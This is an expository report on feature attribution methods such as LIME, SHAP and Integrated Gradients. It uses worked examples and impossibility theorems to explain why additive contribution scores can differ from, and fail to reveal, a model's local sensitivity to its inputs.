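# Why additive attributions such as LIME and SHAP can miss input sensitivity that gradients capture

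## Feature attributions, gradients and what each computes

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature. The model is a function f, which might take a loan applicant's income, debts and credit score and return a probability of default. Given an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features, the user wants to know how much each feature mattered for the output f(x).

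The attribution methods LIME and SHAP describe a prediction as a sum with one term per feature. The gradient also has one number per feature, the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. A feature's attribution and its partial derivative can differ in size and sign, and one can be zero while the other is large.

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly from its present value and the other features stay fixed. This rate is the model's sensitivity to the feature, or its local slope. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the vector of all d rates. If its first entry is 3, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The calculation uses only the model and the input. For a neural network, one forward and one backward pass yield the whole vector. An ensemble of decision trees has no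 useful gradient because its output changes in steps.

In image classification, researchers display the gradient as a heat map over the pixels. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noted that such maps look noisy and suggested a reason: the derivative can fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Their remedy is to add random Gaussian noise to the input n times, take the gradient at each noisy copy, and average:

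(1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

On the Inception image classifier, SmoothGrad gave the best-looking maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel-value range, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. SmoothGrad still returns a slope, averaged over a small neighbourhood of x. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) groups it with the plain gradient for that reason, and describes both as unsuitable for measuring a feature's own effect on the prediction.

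### Additive explanations and LIME

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and several other methods share one form. Each explains the prediction with a simpler function

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ zᵢ′,

where every zᵢ′ is either 1, meaning that feature i is present with the value it has in x, or 0, meaning that it is absent. The coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the value of g with every feature absent. The switches have only two positions, so an additive explanation has a term for taking a feature away but none for raising it a little.

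Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so each method needs a rule for representing an absent feature in the input. Much of what follows depends on that rule.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). For a text, absence means deleting a word; for an image, it means greying out a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME switches off random selections of the features, which gives a set of perturbed versions of x, and runs the model on each. It then weights every version z by its closeness to x:

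π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, sets how far from x a sample can be and still count. Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, limiting the number of nonzero coefficients so that a person can understand the result. This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. The procedure uses only the outputs of f, so it works with any classifier.

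Numerical features have no obvious "absent" state, and *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME defines one. By default, LIME cuts each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and draws samples from all the bins. For each feature, it records a 1 if the sample lands in the same bin as x and a 0 otherwise. A feature's coefficient therefore compares being in the bin of x with being outside it. Whether the coefficient also tracks the gradient depends on choices such as the bins and the kernel width.

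### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the same paper, takes its coefficients from the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. SHAP fills in absent features with values from a background, which is either a single reference input (the baseline) or a distribution of inputs such as the training data.

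Write v(S) for the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from the background. The calculation starts at v(∅), the average output over the background with no feature of x in place. It puts the features back one at a time, in some order, and credits each with the change in v at the moment of its return. The SHAP value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula,

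φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, put the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, software samples the orders or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

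The two common ways to fill in the absent features can give very different answers. Conditional SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee define first, averages only over inputs that match the explained input on the features kept, which preserves correlations between features. Interventional SHAP draws the absent features from the background independently of the features kept. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates the difference with the model f(x, y) = y². In its data the pair (x, y) is nearly always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). At the input (5, 5) the output exceeds its average by about 22.5. Conditional SHAP gives x and y half of this each, although x does not appear in the formula, because in these data x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5. Interventional SHAP gives x nothing and y the full 22.5. The interventional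 answer is the sensible one for questions about the model rather than the data. From here on, "SHAP" without a qualifier means the interventional version.

### The product of two features

Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as a running example. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. Adding one feature to the baseline leaves the output at 0, since f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 0, and adding the other raises it to 1. Whichever feature is added first is therefore credited with 0, and the second is credited with 1. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of (1/2, 1/2).

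The partial derivatives are ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁, so the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1). Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 therefore raises the output by 0.01. A user who mistook the SHAP value of 1/2 for a slope would expect an increase of 0.005.

Moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the SHAP values but not the gradient. Now x₁ already has its baseline value, so resetting it changes nothing in either order, and SHAP attributes the whole difference in output to x₂. The SHAP values are therefore (0, 1), while the slope in x₁ is still 1 because the model and the input are the same. A background can also contain several inputs. If it consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal parts, each feature's SHAP value is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4.

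LIME's output for the same function depends on the kernel width σ. If LIME samples the four on-off patterns equally often, sets absent features to 0, uses Euclidean distance and does not limit the number of coefficients, the least-squares coefficient of each feature is 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). This coefficient is close to 1/2 for a very wide kernel, about 0.73 at σ = 1, and approaches 1 as the kernel narrows. The limit of 1 is the drop in output when one feature goes from 1 to 0, which equals the slope only because f is linear in each feature when the other is fixed.

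| Method, at the input (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SHAP, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP, background half (0, 0) and half (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| LIME, absent features set to 0, σ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

### Completeness and Integrated Gradients

The sums in the SHAP rows are no accident. In each of them the values add up to the prediction minus the average output over the background. This property is completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write as

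Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − E f(X),

with X drawn from the background. The same requirement goes by other names. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, list "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency". A complete method divides a fixed gap among the features, and a feature's share of the gap is its contribution. A contribution has the units of the output, while a slope has units of output per unit of input, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out.

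The gradient has no such constraint, and its entries in the table add up to 2, while the gap from (0, 0) is 1. LIME is not complete either, at least with its usual settings. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns the SHAP values if it has no complexity penalty and uses a particular formula in place of the closeness weights. That formula puts infinite weight on two patterns, all features present and all features absent, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both. It weights the other patterns only by how many features are present. LIME and SHAP therefore have similar forms, but only LIME's weights favour samples near x.

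Derivatives can produce contributions too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, an attribution that averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x and multiplies the result by the distance moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + α(x − b) ) dα.

Integrated Gradients attributions sum to f(x) − f(b) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the method is complete. For the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each partial derivative rises linearly from 0 to 1 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Each derivative averages 1/2 and each coordinate changes by 1, so Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2), the same as SHAP.

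Despite its name, Integrated Gradients is a contribution method. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³ for another purpose, but it also illustrates this point. At the input (5, 1), the slope is 108 in both features, because the function depends only on their sum. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to each feature's distance from the baseline. SHAP with the same baseline assigns 170 and 46. Both methods divide the total of 216 unequally, even though the slopes are equal.

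### Three uses of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has at least three meanings in this literature. In this report it means the local slope, unless we note that a source uses it differently. This is how Smilkov and colleagues use the word, whose "sensitivity map" shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define Sensitivity as an axiom that they think every attribution method should satisfy. If the input x and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. A companion axiom requires a zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend. The gradient can violate the main axiom even though it measures slope exactly, because the output may be flat at x and still differ from the output at the baseline.

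Bilodeau and colleagues use "sensitivity" in its statistical sense. They treat the user as someone who runs a hypothesis test on the model using only the attribution. The null hypothesis might be that the output increases with a feature, and the alternative that it decreases. Sensitivity is the true-positive rate, the probability that the user rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, taken for the least favourable model under consideration. They add that some researchers instead use the word for the effect that perturbations have on the attributions.

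### The question a user brings

People usually consult attributions to make decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would change the predicted probability of default, and someone checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a predicted probability of disease. They also cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

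Each of these users is asking what the output would do if a feature were different. For a very small change, the gradient gives the answer by definition. For a change of a definite size, such as 50 points on a credit score, the answer is the finite effect, which is the output after changing that feature by that amount, with the others fixed, minus the output before. LIME and SHAP report neither quantity directly. Can a user still infer from their attributions how the output would respond to a change in a feature?

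## Contribution to a prediction versus sensitivity to a change

For simple models, a short calculation gives both the SHAP values and the gradient exactly, and the two formulas show how little one has to do with the other. The easiest case is an additive model, in which each feature has its own curve and the output is the sum of the curves' heights:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

### Additive and linear models

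Take any set S of features that leaves out feature i. SHAP compares v(S), where feature i takes background values, with v(S ∪ {i}), where it has its present value xᵢ. In an additive model the terms of all the other features have the same average in both, so they drop out of the difference:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(Xᵢ).

The right-hand side does not depend on S. Feature i therefore earns the same credit in every order, and that credit is its SHAP value:

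φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(Xᵢ), whereas ∂f/∂xᵢ = fᵢ′(xᵢ).

The SHAP value is the height of the feature's curve at xᵢ minus the curve's average height over the background. The partial derivative is the curve's slope at xᵢ. The SHAP value can therefore be large where the curve is flat, or zero where the curve is steep.

The SHAP formula can also be written as E[fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(Xᵢ)], the average change in fᵢ when feature i moves from a background value to its current value. These moves may be large, whereas the slope describes the effect of a small move away from the current value.

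In a linear model each curve is a straight line, fᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ, and the formulas become

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E Xᵢ) and ∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ.

Lundberg and Lee state the SHAP formula for linear models with independent features and credit it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The formula holds for interventional SHAP even without independence, because only the average of each separate term matters in an additive model.

Suppose that a linear model lowers the predicted probability of default by 0.1 percentage points for every extra point of credit score, and that the average score in the background is 650. Three applicants would receive these values for their credit score:

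| Credit score | SHAP value (percentage points) | Slope (percentage points per point of score) | Effect of 50 more points (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | +5 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 650 | 0 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 700 | −5 | −0.1 | −5 |

The same increase in score would lower the predicted risk equally for all three applicants, yet their SHAP values are positive, zero and negative. The applicant at 650 gets zero because her score is average, and she would get zero however large the weight was. The applicant at 600 gets +5 because the negative weight is multiplied by a negative difference from the average. He would be wrong to take this positive value to mean that a higher score raises his predicted risk.

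### A sign that depends on the background

With a curved function the sign of a SHAP value can change even though the model and the input stay the same. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study people who change their own features after seeing an explanation, such as drivers who want a cheaper insurance quote. One of their examples is the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂²

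at the input (16, 4), where the output is 0. The person wants the output to be lower. The slope in x₂ is −2x₂ = −8, so a small increase in x₂ helps. A full unit helps too: going from 4 to 5 lowers the output by 9, while going from 4 to 3 raises it by 7.

The model is additive, so the SHAP value of x₂ is −16 + E X₂². If X₂ is uniform on [2, 5] in the background data, the average of X₂² is 13 and the SHAP value is −3. If X₂ is uniform on [2, 8], the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. An insurer that switched its background data from the first group of customers to the second would change the attribution from negative to positive without changing the pricing model.

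Both values are correct as contributions. The term −x₂² equals −16 at this input, which is 3 below its average over the narrow background and 12 above its average over the wide one. A customer who saw +12 might conclude that x₂ was pushing the price up and that she should reduce x₂, but cutting it from 4 to 3 would raise the price by 7. Vo and colleagues conclude that this person cannot learn from the Shapley value how to change the feature.

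### A model with a step

SHAP and the gradient can also each assign zero to the feature that the other picks out. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, use a model whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise. The background features are independent standard normals, so X₁ is positive half the time and X₂² averages 1. For any input with positive x₁ and x₂ = 1, the output is 2, and SHAP needs the following averages.

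| Features that keep their present values | Average output v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 |

Restoring x₁ raises the average by 1.5, whether or not x₂ has already been restored. Restoring x₂ does not change it in either order, because the square of x₂ is 1, the same as the background average of that square. The SHAP values are therefore (1.5, 0), which add up to the difference between the output of 2 and the average of 0.5.

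The gradient at the same input is (0, 4). While x₁ stays positive, small changes in it have no effect on the output. The slope in x₂ is 4x₂ = 4, and raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 increases the output from 2 to 2.42. A user who ranked the features by SHAP value would put x₁ first and dismiss x₂, the reverse of a ranking by slope.

Neither the SHAP values nor the gradient shows how close x₁ is to the step, since both are the same at x₁ = 0.01 and x₁ = 3. At 0.01, a tiny decrease takes x₁ below zero and the output falls from 2 to −1, while at 3 the same decrease doesn't change the output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fixed x₂ at 2 and varied x₁. They expected x₁ to matter more near the step, but SHAP and the standard version of LIME for tabular data both gave it an attribution of constant size on each side. They concluded that both methods capture global patterns of the model, although people call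 them local explanations.

### The four combinations

A feature's contribution and its slope can be zero or non-zero in any of the four combinations. The last row of the table uses the one-feature model f(x) = x³ at x = 0, with a standard normal background.

| Contribution | Slope | Example | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero | Non-zero | x₂ in x₁ − x₂² at (16, 4) | A small change in the feature alters the output | Whether the two have the same sign |
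| Non-zero | Zero | x₁ in the step model | The model uses the feature somewhere | Whether any change in the feature alone would alter this output |
| Zero | Non-zero | x₂ in the step model at x₂ = 1 | A small change in the feature alters the output | Why the contribution is zero |
| Zero | Zero | x in x³ at x = 0 | The output is flat to first order at this input | Whether the model uses the feature at all |

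A feature with a non-zero contribution and a zero slope may or may not affect the output when changed alone. In the step model, a large enough change in x₁ alters the output, but in another example from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, no change in x₁ does. Their model returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1.001, 1.001, 1.001), x₂ meets the condition on its own, so x₁ can take any value without affecting the output. Yet with each feature uniform on [−2, 2] in the background, SHAP assigns about 0.09 to x₁, because in some background inputs x₂ is below 1 and x₁ decides whether the condition holds. A non-zero SHAP value therefore means that the feature matters in some of the combinations SHAP evaluates, but not necessarily that changing it alone at this input would affect the output.

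The same combination occurs when the input is at the bottom of a dip. Any small move, in either direction, would raise the output. If the output at the bottom is already above the background average, SHAP still gives a positive value.

A feature can contribute zero to a prediction even when the slope is not zero. In a linear model, for example, an average credit score receives a value of zero, whatever its weight. Readers can easily make the mistake of dismissing such a feature. The clinical-trial analysis that Bilodeau and colleagues cite drew this kind of inference about eligibility criteria.

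A feature can matter even when its contribution and its gradient are both zero. For x³ at x = 0, the contribution is zero because the background data is symmetric around 0, and the gradient is zero because the curve is flat at that point. Moving x to 2 would still raise the output to 8.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what a score of zero can establish for a range of importance measures. If a model ignores a feature everywhere, the feature's SHAP value and slope must both be zero, but a zero from either method does not show that the model ignores the feature.

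### Cancellation between coalitions

In an additive model, a SHAP value of zero means that the feature's term is at its background average. When features interact, the value can also be zero because opposing effects cancel. A feature may raise the average output when it joins one coalition, meaning a set S of features that keep their present values, and lower it when it joins another, and SHAP averages these effects.

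Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give an example with the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.3. Consider a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7. The average output over the background is 0.6, because the product X₁X₂ averages 0.3. Setting x₁ to 1 while x₂ still varies gives an average of 1, so x₁ earns +0.4 if it joins first. Setting only x₂ to −0.7 gives an average of −0.7, and the full output is −1.1, so x₁ earns −0.4 if it joins second. Its SHAP value is the mean of +0.4 and −0.4, which is zero.

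For this person, x₂ = −0.7, so the slope in x₁, 1 + 2x₂, is −0.4. Since the model is linear in x₁ when x₂ is fixed, raising x₁ by one unit would lower the output by exactly 0.4. The effect of x₁ depends on x₂, so it has opposite signs in the two coalitions. The slope is +1 when averaged over the background and −0.4 at x₂ = −0.7. SHAP gives the two cases equal weight, although only the second applies to this person.

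The SHAP value of x₁ is exactly zero only when the terms happen to cancel completely, but they can partly cancel without such a coincidence. If x₂ were −0.6 instead, the SHAP value of x₁ would be +0.1 and the slope −0.2, so the attribution would be small and have the opposite sign from the slope.

Hiabu and colleagues also derive a general formula that separates the parts being averaged:

φᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ) + ½ Σⱼ mᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + (1/d) m₁…d(x).

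The main effect mᵢ is the average output with only feature i fixed at its present value, minus the overall average. The interaction mᵢⱼ is the effect of fixing features i and j together at their present values, beyond their two main effects. Later terms do the same for larger groups, and SHAP splits each joint effect equally among the features in the group. Without interactions, only mᵢ remains, which is the additive formula. In the example, the main effect of x₁ is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4.

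Equal splitting also affects how SHAP values change from one input to the next. In an example from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), the true slope is 3 or −3, depending on another feature, but the SHAP values change by only 1.5 or −1.5 per unit.

Hiabu and colleagues point out that the SHAP value for this one person remains misleading even if a plot of SHAP values for many people would reveal the influence of x₁. They propose reporting main effects and interactions separately, so that +0.4 and −0.4 are both visible. Calculating these effects exactly is practical only when the model combines just a few features at a time, as some tree ensembles do.

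It is an open question how often cancellation matters in practice. Raskutti and colleagues discuss it for causal Shapley values, which fill in absent features by simulating interventions on the features kept. They know of no general condition that rules it out and no evidence that it is frequent. They add that averaging is not inherently a defect in a summary, although it can hide effects from someone checking whether a feature is irrelevant.

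### Missing information or a different question

Some researchers conclude from examples like these that SHAP fails at something an explanation of a single prediction ought to do. Hiabu and colleagues call the zero in their example misleading because x₁ clearly affects the output. They also argue that when features are correlated, a local explanation can be meaningful only if it includes all the interactions. Vo and colleagues object on practical grounds that people may act on the attributions they receive, but SHAP values are not a reliable guide to what they should do.

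On the other reading, SHAP values correctly explain why an output differs from the average, and the mistake is using them for something else. This is close to how Lundberg and Lee present the method, with SHAP values explaining how to get from the average prediction to the current one. The applicant's credit score of 650 is average, so it cannot explain why her predicted risk differs from the average, and zero is the right value for it. The slope cannot explain the difference either, since in a linear model it is the same for every applicant, including those the bank accepts.

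Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, object that gradient-based sensitivity analysis explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself. They advise considering what a method explains and what the user wants the explanation for. Contributions are also easier to compare across features. For example, recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its slope by 1,000 but leaves its SHAP value unchanged.

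The calculations favour the second reading as an account of the mathematics. In every example the SHAP value is exactly what its definition requires, and the definition contains no derivative. It does include a background, so a feature's contribution is defined only relative to a specified average. In the insurance example, −3 and +12 come from two different comparisons. Sarpong and Commey put this as "Compared to what?" and recommend that studies report the reference along with the attributions.

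The first reading is stronger as a criticism of how people use SHAP. The loan applicant who wonders whether a better credit score would help is asking about a change, but she sees only a signed number beside the words "credit score", with no warning that it describes the score's contribution to the prediction. Calling the method "local" makes it easier to mistake one for the other. Whether to describe the result as a failure of SHAP or as a misreading depends mostly on what the people who supplied the explanation led the user to expect.

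Making the background local does not close the gap, because SHAP values still measure contributions relative to a nearby average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background inputs near x. At the bottom of a dip, it can turn the positive SHAP value negative, which correctly indicates that the output is lower than at nearby points. As the neighbourhood shrinks, however, the output at x and the average around it become equal, so the values approach zero rather than the slope. In a linear model, wᵢ(xᵢ − E Xᵢ) is zero for a neighbourhood of any width whose mean is x.

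The gradient does not fully solve the user's problem either if she plans a large change. Vo and colleagues illustrate this with a risk score of x² and a customer at x = 5, whose score is 25. The insurer shows him the tangent line, which has a slope of 10. Reducing x costs him 9 per unit for the first three units, so he moves to x = 2 at a cost of 27, expecting the score to fall by 30. It falls by only 21, from 25 to 4, leaving him 6 worse off than if he had done nothing.

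From such cases they derive a condition that any simplified model must meet if it is never to mislead a customer in this way, whatever his costs. The model must not exaggerate the reduction from any change that would really lower the score. LIME, SHAP and tangent lines are not built to meet this condition. They propose instead to recommend a specific change and state the prediction that would result. The customer can then compare the actual improvement with his own cost, as long as he chooses only between following the recommendation and changing nothing.

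## Why a SHAP value does not determine the local slope

The examples so far show that reading a SHAP value as a slope can mislead the user. In a January 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, unless the user knows more about the model, no rule for inferring something about the slope from SHAP values has a guarantee better than guessing. This includes rules that trust only large values and rules that use the values of all the features together.

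### Three models with the same SHAP value

One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the input be x = 0, let the background be uniform on [−1, 1], and define

h(t) = 0 for |t| ≤ 0.2, and h(t) = −3.125(|t| − 0.2) for |t| > 0.2.

The graph of h is flat around the input and falls on both sides. The average of h over the background is −1. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output at the input minus the background average, so for h it is 0 − (−1) = 1.

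Adding 3t to the model changes the slope at the input to 3. The SHAP value is still 1, because the new term is zero at the input and averages zero over the background. Subtracting 3t instead gives a slope of −3 and the same SHAP value.

| Model | Output at 0 | Background average | SHAP value at 0 | Slope at 0 | Output at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(t) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h(t) + 3t | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
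| h(t) − 3t | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −0.6 |
| −2h(t) + 3t | 0 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.6 |

A user who sees a SHAP value of 1 cannot tell which of the first three models she has, even if she also knows the prediction and the average prediction, because all three models share these values.

Models with the same local slope can also have different SHAP values. The model in the last row is identical to h(t) + 3t everywhere within 0.2 of the input, but its SHAP value is −2 because the two models differ farther away. In general, the model st + c·h(t) has slope s and SHAP value c, where s and c can be any two numbers.

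### The user's question as a hypothesis test

The hypothesis test that Bilodeau and colleagues use covers every way of reading an attribution. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output stays flat when the feature moves by up to 0.2, and the alternative that the output rises at a rate of 3. The user can follow any rule that rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that depends only on the attributions, including a coin flip that ignores them.

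The true-negative rate is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Both this rate and the true-positive rate from the first section are worst-case figures.

A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis at random with probability τ has a true-positive rate of τ and a true-negative rate of 1 − τ, which add up to 1 for any τ. By this standard, an attribution is useful only if some test based on it has rates that add up to more than 1.

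In the example, h satisfies the null hypothesis and h(t) + 3t satisfies the alternative. Both have a SHAP value of 1, so the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability r in both cases. She is right about h with probability 1 − r and about h(t) + 3t with probability r. These probabilities add up to 1, so her worst-case rates of being right under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1. For instance, if she rejects whenever the SHAP value exceeds 0.5, she is always right about h(t) + 3t and always wrong about h.

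### The two assumptions and the two theorems

The general result applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the sum rule from the first section. It is linear, in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, if it gives each feature of an additive model the same attribution it would give that feature's curve as a one-feature model.

Completeness and linearity together determine every attribution in an additive model. A one-feature model has only one attribution, and completeness sets it to the output minus the background average. Every complete and linear method therefore assigns feature i the value fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(Xᵢ), the formula derived earlier for SHAP. The proof uses only additive models, so it does not depend on interactions or cancellation.

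The first assumption is that the background puts some probability on feature values outside the neighbourhood [x − δ, x + δ] that the user is asking about. In the example, 80 per cent of the background lies outside [−0.2, 0.2]. If the background is the training data, a single training example outside the neighbourhood can be enough.

The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the models that follow the behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z), meet this condition if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function.

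A user who knows that the model is linear can usually recover the slope by dividing the SHAP value by xᵢ − E Xᵢ. For the applicant with a credit score of 600, this gives +5 / (−50) = −0.1. For the applicant at 650, the SHAP value and xᵢ − E Xᵢ are both zero, so this division cannot recover the slope.

Theorem 3.4 generalises the table above. Under the two assumptions, for any behaviour g within δ of the input and any number φ, the class contains a model that matches g exactly in that neighbourhood and whose attribution for the feature is φ under every complete and linear method.

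The proof constructs this model by keeping g inside the neighbourhood and extending it with straight lines outside. The background distribution has some probability there, so changing a line's slope changes the average output proportionally, and some slope makes the average equal to g(x) − φ. In the example, if the sides of h fall at rate k, the average is −0.32k and the SHAP value is 0.32k. Setting the SHAP value to 1 gives the factor k = 3.125.

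Theorem 3.3 is the result about tests. Take any two local behaviours that the user wants to tell apart. By Theorem 3.4, the class contains a model with each behaviour, and both models can have the same attribution. The argument about h and h(t) + 3t then applies unchanged:

true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1.

The other features' attributions do not help, since neither model has to depend on those features, and features a model does not depend on receive zero. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for groups of features. An earlier theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven shows that continuous attribution methods can fail at inputs near a model's decision boundary. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with their Theorem 3.3, which applies at any input that meets the assumptions.

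The theorem applies to two practical questions from the first section. The loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, a task called algorithmic recourse. Bilodeau and colleagues formalise this by comparing the average output just above the feature's present value with the average just below it. Over a distance of 0.2, h(t) + 3t averages 0.3 above the input and −0.3 below it, and the signs are reversed for h(t) − 3t. The person checking an X-ray model for a watermark wants to know whether the output responds to those pixels at all, which requires distinguishing h(t) from h(t) + 3t.

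### Integrated Gradients and LIME

The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients even though the method is computed entirely from derivatives. In an additive model, the partial derivative in feature i depends only on that feature, so averaging it along the path from the baseline b to the input x and multiplying by xᵢ − bᵢ gives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(bᵢ). The method is therefore linear. It is also complete for sufficiently smooth models, such as those with continuous derivatives.

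Suppose the baseline is −1 and the input is 0, and compare two models. The first is f(t) = t. The second is 0 for t above −0.2 and falls linearly from there to −1 at the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to the feature in both models, although the slope at the input is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The attribution depends on the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so steeper slopes earlier in the path can compensate for a flat slope at the input.

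If Integrated Gradients averages over the uniform background instead of using one baseline, it gives the first three models in the table a value of 1, as SHAP does.

The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues group LIME with SmoothGrad and the gradient as a local method, and they use a version that draws samples from a Gaussian around the input. If all the samples fall within 0.2 of the input and LIME fits a line to the feature's numerical value without a penalty, h contributes nothing to the fit, so the fitted slope is 0 for h and 3 for h(t) + 3t.

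The theorem does not cover LIME, but LIME may still fail to recover the local slope. The standard version for tabular data draws samples from the whole range of each feature, so distant parts of the model can affect its coefficients too. Newer methods may also fail. *Prospector Heads* (2024) avoids both completeness and linearity because of the theorem, so the proof of failure does not apply to it, but avoiding these properties does not prove that it recovers the slope.

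### Small neighbourhoods, where the gradient succeeds

Asking only about a very small neighbourhood does not help SHAP, even though the slope describes small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a test whose null hypothesis is that moving the feature by up to δ changes the output by at most δε/2, and whose alternative is that some such move changes it by more than δε. They prove that, however small δ is, complete and linear methods such as SHAP have no guarantee of doing better than guessing (Proposition 3.6). Their construction requires only that the background distribution have some probability outside the neighbourhood, which remains true as the neighbourhood shrinks.

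Proposition 3.5 states that the gradient solves this task perfectly, with both rates equal to 1, if δ is small enough. But the proof lets δ depend on the model, and no single δ works for all differentiable models. The models 0 and Mt² both have slope 0 at t = 0, but moving to t = δ changes the output of the second by Mδ², which exceeds δε if M > ε/δ. The first model then satisfies the null hypothesis and the second the alternative. Since both have the same gradient at t = 0, the argument against SHAP also applies to the gradient when δ is fixed in advance.

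The result holds for a whole class of models if their curvature is limited, so that the slope changes by at most L per unit of the feature. Within δ of the input, the tangent line differs from the model's output by at most Lδ²/2. If δ is no larger than ε/(2L), this error is at most δε/4. Every model that satisfies the null hypothesis then has a slope of at most 3ε/4 in absolute value, and every model that satisfies the alternative has a steeper slope. The user therefore makes no mistakes if she rejects the null hypothesis whenever the slope is steeper than 3ε/4. For example, with ε = 1 and L = 12.5, δ can be 0.04 and the threshold is 0.75.

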